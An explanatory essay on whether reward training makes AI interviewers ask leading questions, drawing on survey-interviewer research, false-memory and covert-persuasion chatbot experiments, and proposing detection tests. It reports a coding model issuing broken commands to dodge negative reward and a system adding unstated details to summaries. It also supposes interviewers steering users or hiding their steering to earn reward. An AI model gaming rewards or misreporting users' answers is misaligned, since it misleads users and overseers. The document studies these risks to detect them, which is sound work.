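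Half of the 80 owners who accepted the recommendation wanted refunds anyway, so the penalty would apply to true answers as well as false ones. It would also discourage recommendations on technical matters such as server-side rendering, where most owners would welcome them. And it would apply only to defaults that the program could recognise, so an interviewer could avoid it by dropping the "recommended" label and listing refunds first, or by describing refunds more warmly.

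Instead of penalising accepted defaults, a developer could leave those conversations out of the training data, but Cursor had trouble with a similar rule. When its coding model Composer tried to use a tool with an invalid command, the company at first discarded the example. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. An interviewer could use recommendations in the same way on the questions most likely to draw a "don't care". Cursor solved its problem by keeping the broken commands in the data as negative examples. A developer who did that with every accepted default would again penalise the interviewer for the 40 owners who really wanted refunds.

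## How human interviewers behave when easy interviews pay

For decades, survey companies have paid interviewers for completed interviews, and researchers have often checked what the interviewers recorded. These studies are the longest available record of how interviewers behave when an easy interview pays as well as a careful one.

The best-known early result concerns interviewers' beliefs rather than their pay. In 1914, twelve interviewers asked roughly 2,000 destitute men in New York how they had become poor. Stuart Rice reported in 1929 that one interviewer, who wanted to ban alcohol, had recorded drink as the main cause for 62% of his men. A socialist interviewer recorded it for 22% of his, and blamed industrial conditions far more often than the first interviewer did. The interviewers had not chosen whom to question, so the two groups of men should have been similar.

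The men's own explanations differed too. Of those who spoke to the prohibitionist, 34% blamed drink, compared with 11% of those who spoke to the socialist. Rice called this "contagious bias" because the interviewers seemed to have passed their views on to the men. But the interviewers may instead have written down what they expected to hear. NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953) examined interviewers' opinions and expectations as separate sources of error. Either way, interviewers can slant answers without being rewarded for it, so researchers would need to count an AI interviewer's leading questions before and after training to tell whether training increased them.

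### Questions where a "yes" means more work

A filter question determines whether the interviewer asks a further set of questions. If an interviewer asks the pottery owner "Do you post pots to customers?", a yes leads to questions about packaging, insurance and breakages. An interviewer who gets a flat fee per interview earns more per hour when the answer is no.

The steepest fall in "yes" answers comes from a German mental health survey. Its screening questions asked people whether they had ever experienced certain moods or anxieties, and any yes led to a longer section on that disorder. *An Analysis of Interviewer Effects on Screening Questions* (Matschinger, Bernert and Angermeyer, 2005) used 4,286 interviews by 95 interviewers to investigate why the survey was finding implausibly little illness. In November 2000, 79% of interviews included at least one yes to the screening questions,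 but by September 2001 7% did. The project set the data aside and repeated the survey.

Some of the fall may reflect who did the interviewing. Seven interviewers who already knew the questionnaire carried out almost a quarter of the interviews, and 14.5% of theirs included a yes, compared with 44.7% for the other 88 interviewers. Matschinger and colleagues therefore compared each interviewer's later interviews with the same person's earlier ones. Yes answers became rarer with practice, but the decline disappeared when they adjusted for how many interviewers had reached a given interview, such as their fiftieth. They concluded that yes answers fell only for a few small groups of interviewers. The steepest fall was in a group of four, and in another group yes answers became more common.

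Adjusting for the number of interviewers who reach a given interview could remove a real decline along with a false one, because that number always falls as the interview count rises. Matschinger and colleagues avoid the word "cheating" because the data don't show why anyone's behaviour changed. They also did not compare different kinds of pay.

*Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question* (Josten and Trappmann, 2016) makes that comparison in a German survey about work and benefits. The survey company paid its face-to-face interviewers per interview and could do little to check how they asked their questions. It paid its telephone interviewers by the hour, and supervisors often listened in. In the survey's third year, interviewers asked how many close friends and relatives people had outside the household, then asked five questions about each of the closest three. If an interviewer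 recorded that someone had none, the interviewer could skip all 15 questions. A year earlier, the same question had no follow-ups.

| Share of people recorded with fewer than three close contacts | Telephone, hourly pay | Face to face, pay per interview |
|---|---|---|
| Second year, no follow-up questions | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Third year, up to 15 follow-up questions | 14.1% | 40.2% |

Face-to-face and telephone interviews already differed in the second year, perhaps because isolated people are less likely to have a listed telephone number. But when the survey added the follow-ups, the figure rose by 11.5 percentage points in face-to-face interviews and only 0.5 in telephone interviews. The pattern also appeared among 2,996 people whom the same interviewer visited in both years. Their average number of contacts, counting at most three per person, fell from 2.46 to 2.19, while the average for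 people interviewed by telephone in both years barely changed. When the survey dropped the follow-ups in its fourth year, the recorded networks grew again.

Interviewers differed widely in how often they recorded three or more contacts. In the lowest tenth of face-to-face interviewers, each did so in at most 21% of their interviews, compared with at most 78% in the lowest tenth of telephone interviewers. So a minority of interviewers may account for much of the change.

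The face-to-face interviewers were paid differently and supervised less, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pay and supervision. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues varied pay alone in a telephone survey published in 2011. Josten and Trappmann report that answers to the filter questions were no different when interviewers were paid per interview instead of by the hour. Kreuter and colleagues suggested that routine monitoring had kept the interviewers honest, which would mean that rewarding easy interviews harms the data mainly when interviewers aren't monitored.

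### What changes with practice

If interviewers learn that a no saves time, they should collect fewer yes answers as they gain experience. Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman (2015), in *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions*, found this pattern among face-to-face interviewers in the same German survey, while experienced telephone interviewers tended to collect more yes answers. This difference would be expected if pay and supervision matter, though experience also affects who stays in the job.

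Josten and Trappmann found no clear trend of this kind in answers to the question about close contacts. Interviewers recorded large networks slightly less often over their first few face-to-face interviews, then more often from about the tenth. Josten and Trappmann suggest that the shortcut was so obvious that interviewers found it almost at once. Differences between interviewers accounted for about 30% of the variation in face-to-face answers to this question, but about 4% on the telephone. The figure for both methods combined was 21%, compared with about 3% across the filter questions that Kosyakova and colleagues studied. Interviewers can fudge how many close friends someone has more easily than whether that person has a job. Many questions about a website are at least as vague as the one about friends.

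Interviews also get shorter with practice. Olson and Peytchev (2007), in *Effect of interviewer experience on interview pace and interviewer attitudes*, found that newcomers started more slowly than experienced interviewers but sped up faster. Pirralha, Haag and von Maurice, in *Adjusting to the Survey*, found that interviewers sped up similarly during a German telephone survey. Some of this is harmless, because people read a script faster once they know it. But Bergmann and Bristle (2016) cite evidence that experienced interviewers become somewhat less careful about following instructions. Interviews in Zhou and colleagues' training runs also became shorter, and the same two explanations apply.

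None of these studies shows that interviewers began to ask more leading questions. An interviewer who wants to record few friends can type in a low number without asking, ask "You don't have many close friends outside the house, do you?", or ask properly and accept the first number without checking that the person has finished counting. Only the second method uses a leading question, but all three produce the same entry in the data.

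### Suggestions that rescue a conversation

In *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys*, Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen (1997) found from transcripts that interviewers presented the answer options suggestively in more than a quarter of 654 exchanges. In nearly a quarter of 317 exchanges where interviewers asked for reasons or more detail, they did so suggestively, typically with a yes/no question that contained a likely answer.

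This happened especially when something had gone wrong. In one example, an interviewer asked how satisfied someone was with their income, and the person replied "it's not easy but I am not complaining either" before hearing the five options. The interviewer then offered only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". When the person chose "dissatisfied", the interviewer asked whether this was because they were having a hard time making ends meet. Narrowing the choice was a quick way to get a reply that fitted the form, so the interviewer need not have wanted an unhappy answer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did something similar when it recommended answers to a user who didn't understand a question.

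Smit and colleagues then tested how much such repairs matter. Ten interviewers asked 235 people aged 55 and over in a Dutch town whether they had needed to adapt to getting older. After waiting for a first reaction, each interviewer offered some of the five answer options. One group of interviewers offered three options that fitted the reaction, always including "now and then". Another group offered only "often" or only "not often", whichever the person seemed to lean towards.

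When interviewers offered three options, 46% of people chose "now and then". When they suggested a single answer, only 19% chose "now and then", while "often" rose from 19% to 33% and "not often" from 6% to 25%. The suggestions also raised the correlation between people's answers and their age from 0.03 to 0.35, so a researcher would have reported a moderate relationship instead of almost none.

Suggestive follow-ups also affected answers to a later question. After interviewers had asked about adaptations involving family and friends, people rated the influence of ageing on those contacts at a median of 50 out of 100, compared with 15 after neutral follow-ups. The same technique had no effect on ratings of their finances. Only three or four interviewers used each version, so some of these differences could come from the individual interviewers. An earlier experiment, from 1965, found no more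 distortion in answers to leading questions than in answers to others. Another, from 1970, found that directive questions could increase reports of controversial behaviour, which may have made the answers more accurate.

An interviewer can also lead people by reacting to their answers. In 1956, Donald Hildum and Roger Brown reported on telephone interviews with Harvard students about the university's approach to general education. When the interviewer said "good" after answers on one side, later answers moved towards that side, but "mm-hmm" had no such effect. In an earlier Harvard experiment, students steered 24 ordinary conversations, and William Verplanck's *The Control of the Content of Conversation* reported that people stated more opinions when the listener agreed with them. But when other researchers tried to repeat that experiment in 1961, they found that many of their own student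 experimenters had invented or altered results.

People may change their answers because they infer from approval what the interviewer thinks. Ostrom and Goldstein, in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, found that people judged an interviewer to be relatively favourable to an issue if the interviewer said "good" after favourable answers, whatever they had heard beforehand about the interviewer's views. An assistant that replies "Great choice!" when the owner ticks card may similarly hint at which answer it favours to the next question, and someone who checked only the questions would miss the hint.

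### When the feedback stopped

Police interviews with children are a useful comparison because the interviewers are not paid extra for finishing quickly, and they know that a leading question can ruin the evidence. *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) studied eight experienced officers in an American city who questioned children about alleged abuse. The officers had taken a five-day course and followed a detailed protocol built on open prompts such as "Tell me everything that happened." For about a year, psychologists gave them written comments on every transcript and met them every four to eight weeks. The researchers compared 37 interviews from that year with 37 similar ones from the six months after the feedback ended.

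After the feedback ended, officers used fewer open prompts, and questions that offered options or suggested an answer took up a larger share of the interview. Officers spoke about four times on average before asking the first such question, down from about eight during the feedback. The average number of relevant details per interview fell from 211 to 137, though some of that drop may be because more of the children in the earlier group described repeated incidents and so had more to tell. That difference between the groups is a less convincing explanation for the officers' change of style, because all five officers who contributed more than one interview to each group used a larger share of open prompts while they were getting feedback.

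The researchers didn't randomly choose when feedback ended, and they had no group of officers who kept receiving it. Still, the results are consistent with those of a companion study, *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (2002), which compared four ways of training 21 interviewers. Interviewers improved greatly when supervision continued after training, but little after workshops alone.

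These results give some support to both sides of the argument about AI interviewers. The officers drifted towards easier questions without being paid to, which suggests that it is hard to keep asking open questions when closed ones get quick replies. But feedback had made their questions better for a year. It came from experts who read the questions themselves, so officers could not earn approval just by getting an answer.

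### How far the comparison holds

Pay per interview most closely resembles a reward that subtracts a penalty for each question, as in the work of Berant and colleagues. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and a yes to "Do you post pots to customers?" leads to six more questions. A no then prevents 0.30 in penalties. An interviewer could avoid them by asking, "You'll mostly sell to people who come to the shop, I assume?", if an owner who posts a few pots a month doesn't correct the assumption. Berant and colleagues also reward accuracy, which would discourage this because a site with no delivery option would be wrong. The German interviewers had no such incentive, since their fee was the same whether or not the number of friends was right.

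Human interviewers also get tired and bored, which could make their questions worse even if pay had no effect, so evidence about them may overstate the risk from a model. It may also understate the risk, because a human interviewer has to notice a shortcut and be willing to use it, and many will refuse out of conscience or fear of dismissal. Reinforcement learning can make a model use a shortcut more often without any such awareness or willingness.

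Outright falsification should be easier to catch in an AI interviewer than in a human one. A program can flag a recorded answer about delivery if the log contains no question about delivery and no remark about it from the owner. The risk is greater when the interviewer writes its own summary, because it can add things the person never said, as Zhou and colleagues' system did with payment services.

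Surveys also employ many interviewers, and in Germany, comparison with the careful ones helped expose the others. A developer with a single trained model can't make that comparison, but can save a copy from before training and give both versions the same opening request hundreds of times, which no police supervisor could do with an officer. A model also stops changing when its training stops, so it won't return to old habits as the officers did. But if the developer keeps training it on live users, as Cursor does with Composer, last week's check may no longer apply.

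## Whether people and simulated users follow an AI interviewer's lead

An AI interviewer can learn to ask leading questions only if the users who answer during training follow its lead, and those questions do harm only if real people follow it too. Researchers mostly train interviewers on simulated users, who may not react as people do. An interviewer whose suggestions sway only simulated users learns a habit that merely irritates people. But if its suggestions sway only real people, training does not discourage the leading questions it already asks, and the harm begins when the developer releases it.

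### What a simulated user can teach

Zhou and colleagues tested how well their simulated user imitated a person. They gave human annotators the hidden requirements document and an unfinished interview, and asked them to supply the next answer. Across 272 cases, the annotators agreed 72.2% of the time, and the researchers treated the agreed answers as correct. DeepSeek R1, which played the user in tests of the basic method, matched the annotators 67.7% of the time. A model the researchers fine-tuned to play the user during reinforcement learning matched them 70.7% of the time.

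The fine-tuned model appears almost as reliable as a person partly because its figure covers only the cases where the annotators agreed, which were probably easier, while the annotators' figure covers all the cases. Even when the annotators agreed, the model gave a different answer nearly three times in ten.

The test also only checked whether the simulated user could find an answer in a document. The annotators weren't planning a website of their own, and the researchers didn't reword any questions to see whether the answers changed.

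A simulated user that follows its instructions will answer "DontCare" to any question about a subject the document doesn't cover, however the question is worded. Training with it can therefore teach the interviewer which subjects to raise.

Wording starts to affect the reward when the simulated user breaks its instructions. Suppose the document doesn't mention refunds, and marking one refund policy as recommended makes the simulated user accept it once in every 25 questions instead of replying "DontCare". The average reward for those questions rises by 0.04. Training can reinforce even a small advantage if it is consistent, while mistakes unrelated to the wording only add noise.

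Zhou and colleagues couldn't use Claude or GPT-5 as the simulated user, because neither could play a non-expert who says "DontCare" or "DontKnow". These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. If the simulated user always answered, almost every question would earn the maximum reward of 0, so the interviewer would learn very little. A developer might also mistake the constant answers for a sign of good questioning.

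### Whether language models share people's biases

A model trained on human writing might react to loaded questions as people do. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this on nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, which are now several generations old. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew surveys. In some pairs, the second version contained a change known to sway people, such as "forbid" in place of "allow", or a reversed list of options. In others, it contained typing errors, which don't usually affect people's answers. Each model answered every question 50 times.

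None of the nine models shifted its answers as people do on all five biases tested, and some shifted the opposite way. All nine changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to changes of wording than their counterparts without that training, but more to typing errors. Tjuatja and colleagues point out that a model that reacts little to wording could be useful for simulating a "bias-resistant" user. If an interviewer were trained only on such users, their answers would not show that its questions were leading.

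Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that the earlier study was a poor test of the tendency to agree because its questions used negative phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", and the negative form itself affects people's answers. Braun tested 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

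Two developers could therefore use the same reward and end up with different interviewers. Suppose both count "DontCare" replies, and both interviewers sometimes ask, "You'll want card payment, won't you?" A simulated user that leans towards yes may accept the suggestion even when the document doesn't mention payment. One that leans towards no may reject it, which also counts as an answer. Both interviewers then earn the same reward but record opposite wishes. If the developers add a reward for matching the document, the first interviewer loses points when its guesses are wrong, and the second loses points when its guesses are right.

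Models can also react strongly to the order of the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples, and the models' average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order effects in people are generally modest. The paper suggests that the effect may be large partly because the base model had only 3.5 billion parameters. However, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options.

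An interviewer could learn to lead users even when the reward measures how accurately it recovers their intent. Suppose a simulated user sometimes picks the first option regardless of what its document requires. The interviewer then gets more correct records by listing its best guess first, so training will make that order more common. Real owners also tend to pick the first option on a screen, so the interviewer would lead them towards its guess. This would do no harm when the guess was right, but an owner with unusual needs would be more likely to get the wrong website.

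The evidence on defaults is also inconsistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) contrasts a study in which models preferred change on average with another in which they preferred the status quo. Findings on anchoring, the influence of a number mentioned beforehand, conflict as well. Some studies found less anchoring in larger models or those trained to reason, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.

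Some evidence supports using simulated users. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, simulations with language models have predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. A model may therefore be able to predict that a recommendation sways people, and could perhaps reproduce the effect if instructed to. But the same paper cites research in which simulated respondents matched human averages but varied too little from one another. An interviewer trained on them might never encounter the few people who accept everything or nothing.

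As of December 2026, no known study has given both a neutral and a leading version of the same question to the kind of simulated user used to train AI interviewers. Researchers could start with Zhou and colleagues' 272 unfinished interviews, adding or removing a "recommended" label and comparing the replies.

### Witnesses questioned by a chatbot

Experiments on memory give the clearest evidence that people follow a chatbot's misleading questions. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which Loftus co-authored, applies her work on question wording to AI. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups.

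One group went straight to the memory test. Another first filled in a survey with 25 yes/no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which they believed was an AI police interviewer. The last group answered them from a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. It was instructed to agree with people and reinforce their answers. If someone said yes to the camera question, it might confirm the answer, add that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praise their attention to detail.

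The table shows the average share of the five false details that people in each group remembered.

| Group | Soon after the video | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone roughly doubled the number of false memories. Asking them through a chatbot instead of a form made no statistically significant difference, but agreeing with people's answers did. People whose answers the chatbot agreed with were also more confident in their false memories than people who had seen no misleading questions, even a week later.

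The gap between the last group and the first narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 over the week, because the first group came to remember more false details. The memory test may have contributed, since testing for a false detail usually means mentioning it.

An AI interviewer's comments on answers may matter as much as its questions. A system that asks the pottery owner about "your online customers" and then praises the answer at length could make a doubtful assumption seem settled. But Chan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to reinforce errors, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary interviewer would do this or whether training on user feedback would encourage it. The witnesses also had to recall a short video they could not pause or replay, while the owner knows the shop well.

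In a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested false statements instead of misleading questions. They asked 180 people to read an article and then assigned them to five groups. Two groups read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, two discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and one did neither. People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes that effect as too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, and they had no personal stake in the articles. Still, the result suggests that an interviewer can mislead people through the remarks it makes between questions.

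Some people in such experiments may remember correctly but report what they think the researcher expects. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) examined this without a chatbot. People watched a video of a car accident, then saw statements from supposed fellow witnesses that were sometimes misleading about a traffic sign. Those shown misleading statements identified the correct sign less often. In a second experiment, people had four options instead of two and bet points on their answers according to how confident they were. The effect was smaller but did not disappear, and the researchers concluded that it was partly due to people answering as they thought they were expected to.

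If an owner accepts an AI interviewer's wrong suggestion, the requirements document will be wrong whether the owner was being polite or came to believe it. The two cases need different remedies, because an owner who was only being polite could still correct the document later, but one who believed the suggestion wouldn't notice the error.

A chatbot that gets witnesses to describe things in their own words can also strengthen their memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some people gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, others gave it to a person, and the rest gave none. A week later, everyone had the same face-to-face interview. Those who had given an earlier account, to either the chatbot or a person, recalled more details, and did so more accurately, than those who hadn't.

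### Recommended options

People tend to stick with the status quo and with options already selected for them. Jhang calls these tendencies well established, citing human studies going back to 1988, but warns that tests of language models have often mixed up three cues: that an option is what the person already has, that it is what happens if they do nothing, and that someone seems to endorse it.

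The question tools of coding agents combine these cues in different ways. In Codex, a recommended option is also the default, because skipping the question accepts it. Claude Code waits for a reply, so a label there is only an endorsement. The user has to choose an answer anyway, and picking the recommended one saves only the effort of comparing the options.

In Zhou and colleagues' conversation about website monitoring, the two recommendations the hired user accepted were second and third in their lists, so being listed first can't explain every accepted recommendation. But one person's answers can't show how strongly labels affect users of coding tools in general. Even a high acceptance rate would not be evidence of harm by itself, because some of the advice would be good.

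### Candour with a machine

People may follow a human interviewer's lead to avoid seeming rude or ignorant. They might find it easier to contradict an AI interviewer if they care less about how they come across to a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites long-standing evidence that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than with a human. It also cites a 2019 study in which people satisficed less (gave fewer low-effort answers) when a chatbot asked the questions.

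The benefit may shrink as the machine becomes more like a person. In a 2022 study cited in the review, more conversational chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves, but also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Three of the review's four authors work for the company VKL Research, and one of them led a field study of AI interviewing that the review relies on.

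Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a human, and told them which they would get. The interviews were about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65% more text. Only students interviewed by the AI used the button to skip a question, 22 times in total.

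Those students may have felt freer to refuse a machine, or they may have been tired of answering so many questions. Guven and colleagues did not measure candour, and the groups were small. If people refuse machines more readily, they can avoid inventing an opinion. But an interviewer that loses reward for non-answers would then gain more from wording that discourages refusal.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites research by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which people left fewer questions unanswered with AI telephone interviewers than on web forms, but the interviewers carried a higher risk of distorting answers through leading questions. This comparison doesn't show that leading questions caused the lower rate of non-answers, because an interviewer can also press people for an answer, which a web form can't do.

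The person's interests also affect how they answer. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports research finding that AI interviews change how job candidates behave and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate. The pottery owner has no reason to impress the assistant and will suffer from a false answer. But an honest owner can still defer to an assistant that seems to know better, and feeling free to contradict it only helps if the owner notices that something is wrong.

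### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence that AI systems have trouble steering people unnoticed comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned participants to one of two versions for the next eight weeks. One argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other was an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

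The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Among those who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was twice as large, but still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per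 conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

An AI interviewer chooses the subject, so it doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to this in a smaller experiment, where they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted chatbot can have a moderate effect when the conversation is certain to cover its subject.

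People partly noticed the covert arguments. Compared with users of the ordinary version, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, with differences of 0.12 to 0.15 points on five-point scales. If the reward included these ratings, training would discourage this kind of steering, which supports Cursor's argument that real users are hard to fool. However, the two groups trusted and used the chatbot about equally, so a reward based on usage would not have penalized the steering.

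Velez and colleagues also told the chatbot to persuade openly, gave it the opening messages of 437 conversations, and had a model of human preferences rate these replies and the covert ones. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. The comparison included no neutral replies, so it doesn't show that people prefer subtle persuasion to none. But if a reward penalised obvious persuasion more than subtle persuasion, training could make an interviewer's steering harder to notice without removing it.

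### Details that nobody has thought about

The 1-point and 21-point effects are both poor estimates for a leading question. Like the covert arguments, a leading question is short and its purpose is undisclosed, but it always reaches the person, and the interviewer records the answer immediately, as the researchers did after the open conversation. Timing alone could matter a lot. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was about three times the overall figure, though Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting that comparison as causal.

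An interviewer can also do harm without changing anyone's mind for long. Someone who leans towards a basic income after a chat may forget the argument by election day, in which case the chat does no harm. But when an owner ticks "refund" because it is marked, the tick stays in the requirements document even if the owner soon forgets the question.

Political opinions have supports that opinions about a refund policy usually lack. People connect their political opinions with a party, their values and what their friends think, and they keep hearing the other side. A shop owner choosing between two kinds of order confirmation has none of these supports and may reasonably decide that the choice isn't worth much thought. The marked option is then attractive to an owner who is satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

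The political experiment gives only limited support for this explanation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans were likely to have firm views on it, but the covert arguments still had little effect, and they worked no better on people with weaker views. The open conversation may have had a larger effect on people nearer the middle of the scale, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. People without firm opinions aren't necessarily easy to lead. The owner's trust in the assistant's expertise may matter more, but the experiment didn't vary that.

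Small effects can still add up over a long interview. If recommendations changed one answer in twenty, a forty-question interview would end with two altered requirements on average. The owner might not mind unless one of them was important, such as the decision not to take cash.

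## How leading questions could be detected

An owner who has answered forty questions can't tell which two answers would have been different if the assistant had asked fairly. Nobody can observe this directly, because an owner can answer a question for the first time only once. A developer can measure the effect only by comparing groups of people, or in cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Reading transcripts takes less work, but a transcript doesn't show whether a question's wording changed the answer.

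### Changing one question at a time

Split-ballot experiments suit AI interviewers well. The interviewer writes its question as usual, and a separate program then randomly picks which version of it the owner sees. The groups should therefore be alike even in what they have already told the interviewer. The payment question could have four versions:

1. The question as the interviewer wrote it, with the options "card (recommended)", bank transfer, cash on collection and don't care.
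2. A neutral version, with the same list but no label.
3. A reordered version, in which card keeps its label but moves to third place.
4. A version in which card stays at the top but the label moves to cash.

Comparing the original with the neutral version shows the effect of the label, and comparing it with the reordered version shows the effect of being listed first. The version with the label on cash helps explain why the label works. If the label increases answers for cash as much as it did for card, owners are probably following the label wherever it goes. If it increases answers only for card, they may be treating the label as advice and rejecting it when it doesn't suit their shop.

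The number of owners this takes depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If a share *p*₁ of owners choose card in one version and *p*₂ in the other, each version needs about this many owners:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

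The table assumes that half of owners choose card when there is no label, and that the label makes susceptible owners 50 percentage points more likely to choose it.

| Susceptible owners | Share choosing card with the label | Owners needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 385 |
| 10% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 4% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 2% | 51% | 39,000 |

With only 50 owners per version, a developer would detect the largest of these effects about one time in six. Comparing the original with each of the three other versions also creates three chances of a false alarm. If the developer uses a stricter threshold to allow for this, detecting the largest effect requires about 513 owners per version instead of 385.

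The last row of the table is a problem because a model can learn to target a small minority, as a therapy chatbot did when only 2% of its simulated users were susceptible. Few developers could test 78,000 owners, but they can look in advance for a smaller group likely to include the susceptible ones. Suppose 8% of owners replied "you choose" to an earlier question, and this group includes all the susceptible owners. A quarter of the group is then susceptible, so the label shifts the group's answers by 12.5 points. Detecting that shift takes about 243 owners from the group per version, or roughly 6,100 owners in total before selecting the group. The developer has to define the group by what owners said before they saw the test question, because the question's wording could affect anything they say afterwards.

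A split-ballot test can miss an effect if the label attracts some owners and puts off just as many others. The test also needs a version of the question that is actually neutral, and if another language model writes it, that model may add a slant of its own. And the test covers only questions that the interviewer asks, so it can't detect that the interviewer never asked about broken pots. To check for such omissions, the developer could add a question about breakages to a random sample of interviews and see how often the answer changes the requirements document.

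Developers who move the label to cash also give some owners advice that nobody has reason to believe. They should do this only when the owner can easily reverse the choice, and should tell the owner afterwards.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform for research interviews that has much of what such a test needs. Researchers can make it ask the main questions word for word, automatically assign people to versions that differ in wording or order, and share the exact set-up so that others can repeat the study. However, if an interviewer normally makes up its own questions, fixing the wording removes the behaviour being tested. The platform would be more useful after the trained interviewer has done its interviews, for asking new people the questions in its logs.

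### Comparing the interviewer with its earlier self

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its training. A developer can randomly assign users to a checkpoint from before or after training on user feedback, then compare the answers the two collect. If 50% of owners tell the earlier checkpoint that they want only card payment and 60% tell the later one the same, something about the later checkpoint's interviews has changed their answers.

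This comparison covers everything that differs between the two interviewers, including the order of their questions, their comments on answers and the subjects they skip, so the developer doesn't need a list of suspect phrases. But it doesn't show which feature of the interview changed the answers, or which checkpoint came closer to what owners wanted. The answers might differ simply because the later checkpoint explains card fees better. If both checkpoints lead owners in the same way, the answers will match.

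Survey statisticians have a measure of how much an interviewer's habits reduce the precision of a survey. They use ρ (rho) for the share of the variation in answers that comes from who asked the questions, and *m* for the number of interviews each interviewer does. The design effect is the factor by which the interviewers increase the variance of the survey's result:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

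If ρ is 0.01 and each interviewer does 50 interviews, the design effect is 1.49, so the survey is about as precise as one with two thirds as many interviews and no interviewer effects. If a single model does 10,000 interviews, the design effect is about 101, so those interviews are about as precise as 99 independent ones. A result of 50% that seems accurate to within 1 percentage point is then accurate only to within about 10.

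Nobody knows what ρ is for AI interviewers. The calculation treats a model as one draw from all the interviewers the developer might have trained, and those may differ from one another more or less than human interviewers do. Among human interviewers, ρ varies widely. For a single question in Josten and Trappmann's survey, it was about 4% by telephone and 30% face to face.

A company that uses one model for everyone can't estimate ρ from its own data, because the estimate requires answers collected by at least two interviewers. If the model moves every group of owners 10 points towards card, the results will look consistent across cities and months, and more interviews will shrink the apparent margin of error around the wrong figure.

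Comparing two checkpoints is limited for the same reason. Randomly assigning thousands of users to the two models gives a precise estimate of the difference between them, which is enough for a developer to decide whether to release the later one. But a researcher who wants to know whether a reward teaches models to ask leading questions has to train several models with it, because a single model may have settled on card labels by chance.

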